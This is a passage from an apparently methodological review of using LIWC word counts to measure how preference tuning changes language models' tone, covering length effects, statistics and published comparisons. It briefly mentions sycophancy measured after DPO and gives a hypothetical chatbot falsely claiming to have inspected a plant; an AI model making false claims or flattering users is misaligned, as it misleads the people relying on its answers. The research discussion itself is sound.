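Another defence of counting negated words is that they still show what is on the speaker's mind, so "sad" should count in both "I am sad" and "I am not sad". Newman and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people who describe themselves as "not sad" run a higher risk of later depression than people who call themselves "happy". This may be a good argument about people, but it depends on the text having an author whose mind the researcher wants to study.

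Sharma and Sirts looked for effects of context in about 560,000 Reddit posts, some by users who had reported a diagnosis of depression and some by others. They used LIWC to count the words and a neural sentiment model to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral. On topics where the users with depression used relatively more anger and sadness words, their posts were relatively more positive. This suggests that counting emotion words can mislead, but it isn't clear proof, because the regression also held the total rate of negative emotion words constant. Anger and sadness words are part of that total, so the result may reflect the mix of negative words more than their number. The sentiment model was also right about only 66% of the 200 posts the researchers had labelled by hand.

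The sentiment model found more positive and more negative posts among the users with depression, and this difference came from posts with no emotion words. A sentence like "I haven't left the house since March" can convey strong feeling without any word from an emotion list.

Specialist vocabulary causes further errors. If a dictionary lists "kill" under death and "child" under family, then "kill the child process", an ordinary instruction in computing, scores in both categories. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text*, reviewed 43 papers that applied LIWC to software developers' writing and found that 26 had not formally evaluated whether it worked on that kind of text. Users can load their own dictionary to fix such errors, but LIWC-22 can't calculate Analytic from a custom dictionary. The problem is hard to avoid with chatbots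 because the same model may answer questions about code, medicine and cooking.

These objections rest on the difference between reliability and validity, which Hunter and Grant discuss in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, a critique from forensic linguistics. LIWC is reliable in that it always gives the same text the same scores, but those scores can still misrepresent how words are used in that text.

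### Predicting an outcome and explaining it

Researchers often support a psychological reading of LIWC by showing that its scores predict something, such as a diagnosis. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, tested how much that proves. Their co-authors include Boyd, one of LIWC-22's developers. They used five collections of recorded speech in English and Chinese, with between 52 and 275 participants each, and trained classifiers to recognise which participants had depression. The classifiers started from numerical summaries of each person's speech, and in some cases of the transcript, produced by neural networks. The researchers then added the participant's LIWC scores, or one of three substitutes:

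- The rotated scores kept nearly all the information but blended the categories, so that no number stood for "anger" or "pronouns" any more.
- The shuffled scores were real LIWC profiles that belonged to other participants.
- The random scores had realistic values for each category but came from no real profile.

If the real scores helped no more than somebody else's, any improvement could not have come from what the participant said. The researchers measured success with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives people with and without depression equal weight. Adding the real LIWC scores raised macro-F1 by 0.002 in one main setup and lowered it by 0.008 in the other. Compared with shuffled scores, the real scores gave a macro-F1 0.008 higher in the first setup and 0.001 lower in the second. Compared with rotated scores, they gave a macro-F1 0.009 higher in the first and 0.024 higher in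 the second. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The study was too small to show that LIWC contributes nothing. With only five collections, its main test could not have reached the usual threshold for significance, whatever the results. But when the researchers applied the same procedure to numerical summaries of the transcripts' meaning, the real version outperformed the shuffled one by 0.082, so the method can detect a larger effect.

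LIWC was more useful than the neural summaries for describing the differences. In the two English collections, participants with depression tended to use more words about negative feelings, the body, and risk or death. The neural summaries may well contain the same information, but not in a form a person can read. LIWC's descriptions depend on how well its dictionary fits the language. It recognised about 96% of the words in the English collections and 72 to 83% in the Chinese ones.

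A classifier might use LIWC scores to tell almost perfectly which of two matched checkpoints, one from before DPO and one from after, produced an answer. That would show that the wording had changed, but not that the model had become more analytical or confident. Even if LIWC scores added nothing to a classifier that already reads the whole text, they might still be the clearest way to describe what changed.

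### When the author is a model

The research behind the summary variables links people's words to facts about them, such as their grades, their rank or whether they had just told a lie. None of it tested language models, and its explanations often don't carry over to them. For example, Newman and colleagues suggest that liars say "I" less often to distance themselves from the lie, use negative words because they feel guilty, and tell simpler stories because inventing one takes mental effort. There is no reason to assume that any of this happens when a chatbot gives a wrong answer.

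A chatbot might write, "I checked the plant myself, but I found nothing unusual except a few dry leaves." This is false, since a chatbot can't have inspected the plant. Yet 20% of the words are first-person singular pronouns and 13% are exclusive words, compared with averages of about 4% and 5% in Newman and colleagues' studies, and there are no motion verbs or negative emotion words. One sentence is too short for a reliable score, but the 2003 formula would rate a longer answer in the same style as honest. A model's high Authentic score therefore describes its wording and isn't evidence that the model is sincere.

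Clout has a similar problem. Much of a chatbot's work is telling users what to do, which calls for "you" far more often than "I". That pattern is associated with high status among people, but in a chatbot's answer it may simply reflect the task.

The category percentages show how a text has changed, such as a doubling in the share of second-person pronouns between two checkpoints, without depending on any theory about the author. A study that reports a change in a summary variable should therefore also report the categories behind it. Authentic might rise because the model now adds "I'm happy to help" to every answer, which is a change in manners, or because it has started to write "except" and "without", which may mean that its advice has become more precise.

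## How can LIWC scores of short and long answers be compared fairly?

LIWC's category scores are percentages, which remove the effect of length only if the extra text has the same mix of words as the rest. The text that preference optimisation adds is often of a different kind, such as background, caveats or a friendly closing, so the scores can still change as answers get longer.

### What extra text does to a percentage

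Suppose an answer has 100 words, 4 of them positive, so it scores 4% for positive words. If tuning adds 100 words of neutral background, the score falls to 2%. If tuning instead adds a 20-word friendly closing with 4 positive words, the score rises to 6.7%. The original sentences are unchanged in both cases. In general, adding $k$ words with score $s_k$ to an answer of $n$ words with score $s_n$ gives

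$$s = \frac{n\,s_n + k\,s_k}{n+k},$$

so the score moves towards that of the new text, and the more new text there is, the further it moves.

A reader might not find the version with the neutral background any colder, because it has the same four positive words. Conversely, if answers double from 100 words to 200 and the LIWC score stays at 4%, each answer has eight positive words instead of four. A study of tuned models should therefore report the number of category words per answer alongside the percentage.

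### Why scores from short answers are less reliable

Imagine that every word in an answer has a 2% chance of belonging to some category, independently of the other words. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an answer's score, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

with $p = 0.02$. That is 1.4 percentage points for a 100-word answer and 0.7 for a 400-word answer. About 13% of the 100-word answers would contain no word from the category at all.

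Once a word appears in a text, it is more likely to appear again, so words do not occur independently. *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions* (2026) measured the gaps between repetitions of words in Charles Darwin's *The Voyage of the Beagle*. Function words recurred at nearly random intervals, but topical words such as "strait" came in clusters. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) found that word rates also differ between texts by more than chance would produce, especially for rarer words. LIWC's emotion and topic categories should therefore be noisier than the simple formula implies, and its grammatical categories less so.

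*Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) uses the beta-binomial model for such clustering, which lets a word's rate vary from text to text. Under that model, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]},$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly category words cluster within an answer. Even a small value matters. With $\rho = 0.01$, the standard error is 2.0 points at 100 words and 1.6 at 400, and it never falls below 1.4, however long the answer. A researcher who wants more precision therefore gains more from extra prompts than from longer answers.

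Random errors in category percentages average out over many prompts, but errors in the summary variables may not, because of their percentile scale. Suppose a model's style should always score 84, one standard deviation above the mean. If short answers add a random error of one standard deviation, their average score is 76, because an upward error raises the score less than an equal downward error lowers it. Short and long answers in the same style would differ by 8 points.

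LIWC also leaves a summary variable blank when a text, such as the single word "Stop.", contains too little information to calculate it. If this happens mostly to the shorter answers from before tuning, that checkpoint's average covers only its longer answers.

Even for human writers, LIWC scores are more informative when the text is longer. *Measuring Emotions in the COVID-19 Real World Worry Dataset* (2020) compares the emotions people reported with the words they used. LIWC categories explained up to 10% of the variation in reported emotion for longer texts, but up to 3% for tweet-length texts. A meta-analysis, *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (2022), likewise found that LIWC's correlations with personality were mostly stronger for longer texts.

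### Is length a cause or a consequence?

Researchers often adjust the scores for word count, but whether they should depends on the question. For example, a researcher may want to know whether people prefer answers with more positive words. An answer's length may affect both its share of positive words and how often people prefer it. Length is then a confounder, and the researcher should adjust for it.

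In a comparison of matched checkpoints, however, length is a mediator, a step between cause and effect. Tuning changes the length of answers, which alters their mix of words. An answer's length can't have determined which checkpoint wrote it. Adjusting for length therefore removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure.

A researcher may want to know how tuning would have changed the wording if the model's answers had not grown longer. This question can have several answers. If tuning adds a friendly closing, the model could have kept the old length by leaving out the closing or by cutting something else. The two versions would have very different LIWC scores.

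Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, used SFT to teach a model a brief, plain style, and the median answer fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The model also gave about 22 percentage points fewer of the warnings that Korean industry rules require in investment advice. When Han adjusted for the logarithm of length, the training appeared to have made warnings more common. Han rejected that result because length was itself a consequence of the training.

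Han then asked the original and the trained model for answers of the same length. The gap between them was 3 to 5 points when the target was 400 or 800 characters, with no clear gap at 100 or 200. Most of the missing warnings therefore seem to be due to the shorter answers. Han could not confirm that the right checkpoint had produced each set of answers about investments, so the experiment is more useful as an example of the method than for its exact figures.

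### What each adjustment estimates

A regression on word count compares answers to the same prompt while holding length constant:

$$m_{ij} = \alpha_i + \tau\,T_{ij} + \lambda \log n_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the LIWC score of answer $j$ to prompt $i$, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline for that prompt, $T_{ij}$ is 1 for answers from after tuning and 0 for answers from before, $n_{ij}$ is the number of words in the answer, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\tau$ is the total change in score if the $\lambda$ term is left out. When the term is included, $\tau$ is the difference in score between answers of equal length from before and after tuning, provided that length affects the score in the same way in both.

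Those answers may still differ in other ways. For example, 60 words could be a typical length for the SFT checkpoint, while the tuned checkpoint might write so little only when it refuses a request. If the two checkpoints' answer lengths barely overlap, the regression also has to extrapolate.

Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*, show how much adjusting for word count can matter. They had three models answer 5,000 messages from people who care for someone with dementia. The instructions assigned the model one of four roles, such as coaching the caregiver or simply listening. Answers in all four roles were shorter than ordinary answers and had a higher type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number. Short texts have less room for repetition, so they score higher on this measure. After adjustment for word count, the ratio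 was lower than for ordinary answers in all four roles. Answers in the listening role were more polite than ordinary answers before the adjustment and less polite after it.

Length may explain some of the LIWC differences between roles in Goel and colleagues' study, because their adjusted regressions cover eight other measures and none of the LIWC scores. They conclude more generally that length alone does not explain the differences in language.

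A useful way to report an adjustment for word count is to give the share of each effect that remains, as *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) does. With word count held constant, two of its main effects kept 92 to 94% of their size and another kept 73%. In a study that compares text before and after tuning, the part that disappears may be a real effect of tuning that works through length, rather than an error.

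Another option is to compare excerpts of equal length. LIWC-22 can split texts into segments of roughly a chosen number of words, so a researcher could score only the first 100 words of every answer. This estimates how openings have changed but misses anything that tuning adds later in the answer.

The opening of an answer can differ a lot from the rest. When Han cut long training answers down to the length of short ones, the share of answers containing a cautious phrase fell from 52% to 24%, and the share containing a clarifying question fell from 34% to 9%. Choosing excerpts at random avoids favouring the opening, but the comparison then describes an average passage rather than the whole answer.

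Researchers can instead keep whole answers and compare only pairs of similar length, but this may leave few pairs. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical models, four of the comparisons between a tuned model and its starting model had similar-length answers for only 6 to 50 of the 516 questions.

Scoring each part of an answer separately shows where the wording changed. LIWC-22 has a tool for stories that divides each text into fifths, and *Applying LIWC-22 for computational narrative analysis* recommends at least 250 words, so that each fifth has 50. Fifths are hard to compare when answers differ in length, because the last fifth is 20 words in a 100-word answer and 100 words in a 500-word answer. When answers have grown longer, it works better to score a fixed number of words from the start and from the end. Researchers can pool the endings of many answers to get enough text.

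The table applies these methods to the answer that gained a 20-word friendly closing, assuming that the original's positive words were evenly spread.

| Method | Positive words, before → after | What the method estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 4% → 6.7% | The total change, including any that comes through length |
| Regression on word count | Depends on the other answers in the study | The difference between answers of equal length |
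| First 100 words | 4% → 4% | The change in how answers begin |
| Last 20 words | 4% → 20% | The change in how answers end |
| Asking for equal length | Requires new answers | The change when an instruction sets the length |

The scores of whole answers should be the main result, because they describe what users receive. Scores by position in the answer can then explain differences between the checkpoints. Asking both checkpoints for the same length is the most direct test of how much of the difference depends on length, although a tuned model may follow the length instruction more closely.

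### How richer answers can look more similar

Length can also distort comparisons of how closely a model's language resembles someone else's. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, studied whether models reuse the grammar of the person they are talking to. Eight open base models and their eight tuned versions each supplied one speaker's lines in 707 everyday conversations. Eberstadt broke the previous human line into grammatical rules, such as a noun phrase made of an article and a noun, and checked which of them appeared in the model's reply.

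The odds that a grammatical rule from the user's message reappeared in the reply were 1.56 times as high for the tuned models as for the base models. This doesn't show that tuning taught models to echo the user's grammar, because the tuned models' replies also contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to match. Among replies with the same number of different rules, the tuned models' odds were only 0.60 times those of the base models. Tuned replies also overlapped more with lines picked at random from other conversations, which they can't have been echoing.

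Tuning affects both the number of rules in a reply and its length, so Eberstadt presents the adjusted figure as a description, not a causal effect. The comparison with unrelated lines is more convincing because it leaves the replies unchanged.

Length also affects how many answers contain at least one word from a LIWC category. If anger words make up 0.5% of all words and occur independently, 39% of 100-word answers contain at least one, compared with 87% of 400-word answers. Whole LIWC profiles can also look more alike when answers are longer, because longer texts have less random error. A researcher who finds that tuned answers have become more like human answers to the same prompts should therefore check whether they have also become more like human answers to other prompts.

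### Cleaning the text

LIWC would treat computer code and web addresses as words, so researchers have to remove them before scoring. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, did this for 27,803 records of models carrying out tasks with software tools. Their program applied the following rules in order:

1. If a message is in JSON, a format for structured data, keep only the fields that contain prose.
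2. Remove code, markup tags, web addresses, file paths and long numbers or identifiers.
3. Drop any line that starts with a command prompt, has fewer than two words or consists of less than 55% letters.
4. Remove the symbols that mark headings, bullet points and quotations, but keep their text.

Code has to be removed before heading symbols, because a line that starts with "#" can be a heading in an answer or a comment in a program.

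Rules like these can remove more text from one checkpoint's answers than from the other's. If tuning adds tables and one-word headings, the third rule deletes them, so a study should report how many words each checkpoint loses and count formatting separately. Cleaning also leaves some effects of formatting in place. For example, "You should water it once a week" might become the bullet point "Water weekly", which drops two pronouns, an auxiliary verb and an article, although the tone may be no different.

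Zhao and colleagues discarded texts that had fewer than 50 words after cleaning. In a comparison of checkpoints before and after preference optimisation, such a limit could remove mostly answers from the checkpoint that writes less. Researchers can avoid this by joining several answers from the same checkpoint to the same prompt. If the joined text is still too short, they should drop that prompt for both checkpoints.

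### A complete before-and-after test

The test starts with matched SFT and DPO checkpoints that each answer every prompt several times. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this design for fiction in *Narrative Flattening*, but without LIWC. They gave four successive checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the same story openings and sampled five continuations from each. They also checked whether their results held when they included length in the regression and when they fixed the number of sentences.

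The limit on answer length has to be high enough for answers to finish. In Han's main comparison of style, a 700-token limit cut off 75% of the original model's answers. When answers are cut off, researchers can't measure their full length or examine their closing lines, where a change in warmth may be easiest to see.

After cleaning and scoring, the researcher averages each checkpoint's scores for a prompt and subtracts the earlier checkpoint's average from the later one's. Comparing the checkpoints on the same prompt matters because prompts call for very different vocabulary. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) similarly treats 1,348 answers to 68 questions as groups of related answers, since analysing them as independent would exaggerate the statistical significance.

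With $N$ prompts and $K$ answers per prompt from each checkpoint, the standard error of the average change is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2 + 2\sigma_s^2/K}{N}},$$

where $\sigma_p$ is how much the true change varies between prompts and $\sigma_s$ is how much scores vary between answers by one checkpoint to one prompt. Suppose these are 1 and 2 percentage points. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.30 points for one answer per prompt, 0.16 for five and 0.12 for twenty. Beyond about five answers, new prompts are a better use of the effort.

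Zhao and colleagues used LIWC-22 to compute 107 scores per text. If tuning changed none of them, about five would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Goel and colleagues limited this problem with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than $0.05k/M$, where $k$ is its place in the order, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. On average, at most about 5% of these significant results should then be false positives. It is better still to name a few categories in advance, such as positive emotion and second-person pronouns, and treat the rest as exploratory.

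A statistically significant change can be too small to matter, so the report also needs effect sizes. A common one for paired data is Cohen's $d$, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across prompts. But $d$ depends on the number of answers per prompt. In the example above, an average change of 0.4 points gives a $d$ of 0.13 with one answer per prompt and 0.34 with twenty, because averaging reduces noise. Goel and colleagues averaged six answers per message and report a $d$ of 0.53 between two models' scores for emotional language, although the scores were 4.5% and 4.2%. Changes in percentage points and in words per answer are easier to interpret.

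These statistics describe one pair of checkpoints, and another training run might give different results. Han trained the same model three times with the same recipe, and the median answer lengths were 152, 74 and 118 characters. A claim about DPO in general therefore needs several training runs, preferably on more than one model.

The last step is to test whether readers notice the change. They should judge answers from both checkpoints, without knowing which is which, on the quality that the LIWC result suggests, such as warmth. Goel and colleagues' results show why this is necessary. Their sympathetic role and their listening-only role both increased the use of pronouns, which the researchers read as a sign of attention to the caregiver. But people rated the sympathetic role highest for emotional support, at 3.83 out of 5, and the listening-only role lowest, at 3.12.

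An LLM grader can score more answers than people can, but it may score longer answers higher. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) suppressed a model's internal patterns associated with empathy, and GPT-4o's ratings of one kind of empathy fell by 0.40 points. With length and prompt held constant, the drop was only 0.13 points and no longer clearly different from zero. Scores from a separate classifier that read only the first 64 tokens fell by about 0.2 points with or without this adjustment.

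Repeated gradings can agree closely, as they do in PRISM-X, even if the grader favours longer answers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a better check, in which people score a sample of the same answers and the researcher tests whether the gap between the grader's scores and theirs grows with answer length. In the paper's simulated data, the grader gave an extra 0.23 points for each additional 9.5 words, although it had passed every earlier test of consistency and agreement.

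## What has LIWC shown about the tone and wording of tuned models?

No published study appears to have run LIWC on matched checkpoints from before and after DPO or training against a reward model. The closest study compares base models with finished assistants. Others compare finished assistants with people, or one assistant with itself under different instructions. These studies describe how tuned models write, but can't show how much of that style comes from preference optimisation.

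*Answering in the User's Variety* lists ten public pairs of SFT and DPO checkpoints, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that researchers could use for the missing study.

*Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) uses a sentiment score rather than LIWC to compare summaries from an SFT model with summaries from versions tuned with PPO and DPO. The score fell from 0.210 after SFT to 0.121 with PPO and 0.138 with DPO, which the paper describes as a shift towards neutral language. Preference optimisation therefore doesn't always make text warmer, at least in summaries.

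*You've Changed* (2025) uses LIWC scores, among other features, to detect that a company has modified a model that outsiders can reach only through an online interface. It compares the model's text from before and after the change, but outsiders usually can't tell what the company did to the model.

### Base models and finished assistants

People who talk to each other tend to pick up each other's wording. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether language models do the same. They used the base and tuned versions of four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four models from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 1 to 27 billion.

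Each model read the first five turns of a conversation between two people and then wrote one speaker's remaining lines, with a limit of 40 tokens per line. The conversations came from 707 everyday dialogues, 1,000 film scenes and 1,000 radio interviews. For each of nine LIWC classes of function words, the researchers compared the model's line with the line before it:

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

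Here $a$ and $b$ are the percentages of each line's words that belong to the class. Equal percentages give a match of 1, and 10% against 5% gives 0.67. If only one line contains words from the class, the match is 0.

The table gives the average match over the nine classes and the four models in each family. The "random line" comes from an unrelated conversation.

| Who wrote the line | Everyday dialogue | Film scenes | Radio interviews |
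|---|---|---|---|
| The original human speaker | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.530 |
| Random line | 0.505 | 0.523 | 0.480 |
| Llama, base → tuned | 0.575 → 0.542 | 0.586 → 0.528 | 0.528 → 0.532 |
| Gemma, base → tuned | 0.573 → 0.525 | 0.586 → 0.516 | 0.522 → 0.523 |

In everyday dialogue and film scenes, all eight tuned models matched the previous line less closely than their base versions did. In the radio interviews, seven of the eight matched it slightly more closely. Blevins and colleagues conclude that tuned models generally converge less, but in their results this depends on the kind of conversation.

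The tuned Llama models were close to the human speakers on most of the nine classes, but several tuned Gemma models fell below them, especially on impersonal pronouns, articles and conjunctions. In everyday dialogue, tuning lowered the largest Gemma model's match on conjunctions from 0.545 to 0.405, while the human speakers scored 0.500.

A low match doesn't show whether a model uses a class of words too much or too little, so the researchers looked at conjunctions more closely. The largest tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47% of its lines, and more than its base version in 59%. In the paper's example, a shop assistant points out where the medicine is. The base model replies "Thank you." and the tuned model replies "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The tuned reply has nine words and the base reply has two, so part of the increase in conjunctions may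 come from longer lines.

A high match can also be misleading. The largest base Llama model matched the previous line on quantifiers, such as "some" and "many", better than people did. But it also used fewer quantifiers than people, whether or not the previous line contained one. Most lines contain no quantifier, and two consecutive lines without one presumably count as a perfect match. A model can therefore seem to adapt to its partner just by avoiding a rare class of words.

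These comparisons can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation, because the tuned versions had also been through SFT. SFT alone could have taught the Gemma model to start a reply with "And". The task was to continue a text, which may also have favoured the base models.

The finding also depends on the measure of similarity. In Eberstadt's study, grammatical overlap rose with tuning, but similarity in vocabulary rose in four of the eight pairs of models and fell in the other four.

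### How closely ChatGPT follows its users

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, turned from staged dialogues to real ones, using ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. The sample has up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages, with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The measure is how much more often a reply contains a class of words when the message before it does:

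$$\text{convergence} = P(\text{reply has the class} \mid \text{message has it}) - P(\text{reply has the class})$$

If 60% of all replies contain a negation, but 70% of replies to messages with a negation do, the score is 0.10.

In English, ChatGPT's average convergence score over the nine classes was 0.068 and its users' was 0.035. The users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapted to each other in everyday dialogues (0.036), and somewhat more than people in technical support chats (0.020 to 0.022). ChatGPT's score was at least 95% higher than its users' in every language. Convergence didn't consistently rise or fall as conversations went on.

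The largest gap was for negations, where ChatGPT scored 0.213 and its users 0.081. Some of this gap may have little to do with style. If someone pastes a paragraph and asks for corrections, the corrected version will repeat its negations. Messages that contain a negation are also likely to be longer than average, and may get longer replies.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that tuned models usually converge less than base models. ChatGPT converged more than its users, but the study didn't compare it with a base version. Blevins acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of later training from those of pretraining.

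### Advice from models and people

LIWC studies of finished models more often compare them with human writers. *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) compares replies written to help someone who had received an abusive message online, such as "You are a loser." The researchers collected 604 replies from members of the public, 648 from mental health professionals and 2,400 from four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Pixtral 12B. They gave the models no special instruction to be warm. The table shows the average LIWC summary scores, which appear to cover only about 600 of the models' replies.

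| Summary variable | Models | Professionals | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 76.7 | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Clout | 76.1 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Authentic | 46.2 | 36.2 | 28.7 |
| Analytic | 35.8 | 25.6 | 21.8 |

The models scored higher on all four measures, with by far the largest gap on Tone. Bergner and colleagues link Tone and Authentic to emotional validation, Clout to encouraging action, and Analytic to seeing the other person's point of view. But some of the gap may have a simpler explanation. In both GPT-4o replies printed in the paper, the model drafts a polite answer for the user to send to the harasser, and one draft ends "Wishing you a wonderful day!" LIWC counts those positive words towards the model's Tone score, although they are meant for the harasser. Similarly, "I" in a draft refers to the user but can raise the model's Authentic score.

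The models' replies were also longer. The researchers checked that length didn't explain GPT-4o's ratings of how empathic the replies were, but they don't mention a similar check for the LIWC scores.

A separate group of 431 people imagined receiving the abuse and rated replies from GPT-4o, professionals and members of the public. They felt more heard by GPT-4o (5.4 on a seven-point scale) than by the professionals (4.2) or the public (4.4). These ratings are consistent with the LIWC scores, but the models also suggested far more ways of coping (5.6 per reply, against 1.3 from people), so positive wording may not be what readers valued.

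*Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025) reports individual categories instead of summary variables. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to posts about mental health contained fewer positive words than Reddit users' replies, 3.2% compared with 3.8%. They also contained 90% fewer anger words, almost no swearing, 43% fewer negations and 22% more anxiety words. A model can therefore score higher than people on Tone without using more positive words, if it avoids angry ones. The summary scores in *Empathy on Demand* don't show whether the difference in Tone there came from more positive words or fewer angry ones.

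### Imitations of four writers

If tuning gave every model the same positive tone, that tone should persist when models imitate other people. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and for tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Each model wrote 300 poems per poet and 3,000 tweets per politician. The table gives the median Tone score.

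| Writer | Original | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman | 51 | 66 | 45 | 72 |
| Wordsworth | 63 | 85 | 61 | 85 |
| Trump | 20 | 76 | 3 | 34 |
| Obama | 20 | 97 | 89 | 78 |

GPT-4o's versions of Trump's tweets were far more positive than the originals, while Gemini's were far more negative. Gemini's imitations of Whitman were also slightly less positive than the originals, and its imitations of Wordsworth showed no clear difference. Alsadhan concludes that the models share a positivity bias, probably caused by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The figures fit this conclusion for GPT-4o and Claude, but not for Gemini. A study of finished models also can't identify what caused the bias.

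The tweets are hard to score with LIWC because they average only 15 to 19 tokens, less than the recommended minimum. Trump's and Obama's own tweets have exactly the same median Tone, 20.23, which is probably the score LIWC gives to any text in which it finds no positive or negative words. If so, LIWC scored the typical original tweet as neutral, and a single positive word could have raised a tweet's score a lot. GPT-4o and Gemini still differ, since their scores lie on opposite sides of the neutral value.

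The topics may have differed too. Alsadhan asked for tweets about economics and healthcare, but doesn't mention limiting the politicians' own tweets to those subjects.

Gemini's score of 3 reflects how it represents Trump's style, which the prompt asked it to imitate, rather than its normal tone. The same model scored 89 when imitating Obama. The experiment is therefore evidence that tuned models don't all use one fixed tone for every task, but they could still share a friendly default when nobody asks for a particular style.

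Alsadhan also trained classifiers to tell the originals from the imitations, using the four LIWC summary scores, three readability measures, and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model. The classifiers were right 84 to 96% of the time, depending on the writer and the model. Perplexity was the most useful feature in most cases, so this accuracy is not evidence that LIWC alone could identify a model's writing.

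### When an instruction sets the tone

Researchers can test whether LIWC detects a change in tone by changing the tone on purpose. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to build two versions of a chatbot that helped people find an embassy on a map. They instructed one to be warm and encouraging and the other to be brief and stick to the task. Both gave the same route.

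The two versions differed consistently in the LIWC categories related to emotion and relationships, and answers varied much less within each version than between them. LIWC can therefore detect a strong change in style, even in a practical task with little emotional content. But the friendly version also occasionally remarked on landmarks and offered local tips, so the versions differed somewhat in content as well as style. The contrast was also much stronger than the half-point changes in sycophancy and relationship-seeking that Kirk and colleagues measured after DPO, and LIWC might miss changes that small.

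The 155 people who used the friendly version were more satisfied than the 157 who used the direct one, by about 6 points on a scale from 19 to 133. They also found the embassy more often (76% against 62%). People who only read step-by-step instructions did best.

*Mind What You Ask For* (2025) asked several models to argue either emotionally or rationally and compared these arguments with their ordinary answers. The models used the most words of certainty and the most all-or-nothing words, such as "always" and "never", when told to argue emotionally. The effect on LIWC's causal category, which includes words such as "because", differed between models. Two Llama models used more causal words when arguing emotionally, while every other model used more in its rational or ordinary answers.

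These experiments changed the models' instructions but not their parameters. A company can change a chatbot's tone in the same way, as OpenAI did when it first responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy. A researcher who uses LIWC to compare two versions of a public chatbot could therefore mistake the effect of new instructions for the effect of training.

### Which differences recur

The next table combines the comparisons of human and model text that used summary variables. For poems and tweets, it counts the six pairings of a writer with a model in each genre. "Unclear" means the difference was not statistically significant.

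| Summary variable | Imitated poems | Imitated tweets | Supportive advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 4 higher, 1 lower, 1 unclear | 5 higher, 1 lower | Higher |
| Analytic | 6 higher | 5 lower, 1 unclear | Higher |
| Authentic | 6 higher | 1 higher, 4 lower, 1 unclear | Higher |
| Clout | 1 higher, 2 lower, 3 unclear | 3 higher, 3 lower | Higher |

The most consistent result is that the models' text has a more positive Tone than human writing. This holds for nine of the twelve imitations and for the supportive advice, and all three exceptions come from Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Tone is a composite score, and the study of mental health answers shows that a model's answers can contain fewer positive words than people's.

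Analytic and Authentic scores depend mainly on genre. Models scored higher than the poets on both, but mostly lower than the politicians. Alsadhan describes higher Analytic scores as a universal trend, but this does not hold for the tweets. Clout scores vary by model even within a genre. In the tweets, GPT-4o scored higher than both politicians, while Claude scored lower than both.

The only repeated result that compares models with their own tuned versions comes from the eight base and tuned pairs. In two of the three kinds of dialogue, every tuned model matched its conversation partner's function words less closely than its base model did, but this did not hold in the third. Only one study reports the drop in anger words and swearing, and it compared the models with Reddit users, who probably swear more than most people who give advice. The increase in conjunctions was found in a single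 Gemma model.

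## Which stage of training changes the style?

Most studies of grammar and vocabulary compare a base model with a finished assistant, so, like the LIWC comparisons, they can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference optimisation. A few newer studies also include the checkpoints in between.

### Grammar before and after tuning

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a method for describing how kinds of speech and writing differ. A program labels the grammar of a text and counts 67 features, such as past-tense verbs, contractions and nouns made from verbs. LIWC looks up words in lists, whereas many of Biber's features are whole constructions. Biber then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of features that rise and fall together across texts. Each group defines a dimension, and a text's position on dimension $k$ is

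$$D_k = \sum_{f\in P_k} z_f - \sum_{f\in N_k} z_f$$

Here $z_f$ is how many standard deviations the text's rate of feature $f$ lies above the average, $P_k$ is the set of features that mark one end of the dimension, and $N_k$ is the set that marks the other. English has six dimensions. One runs from involved text, such as a chat between friends, to informational text, such as an encyclopedia entry. Another measures how narrative a text is.

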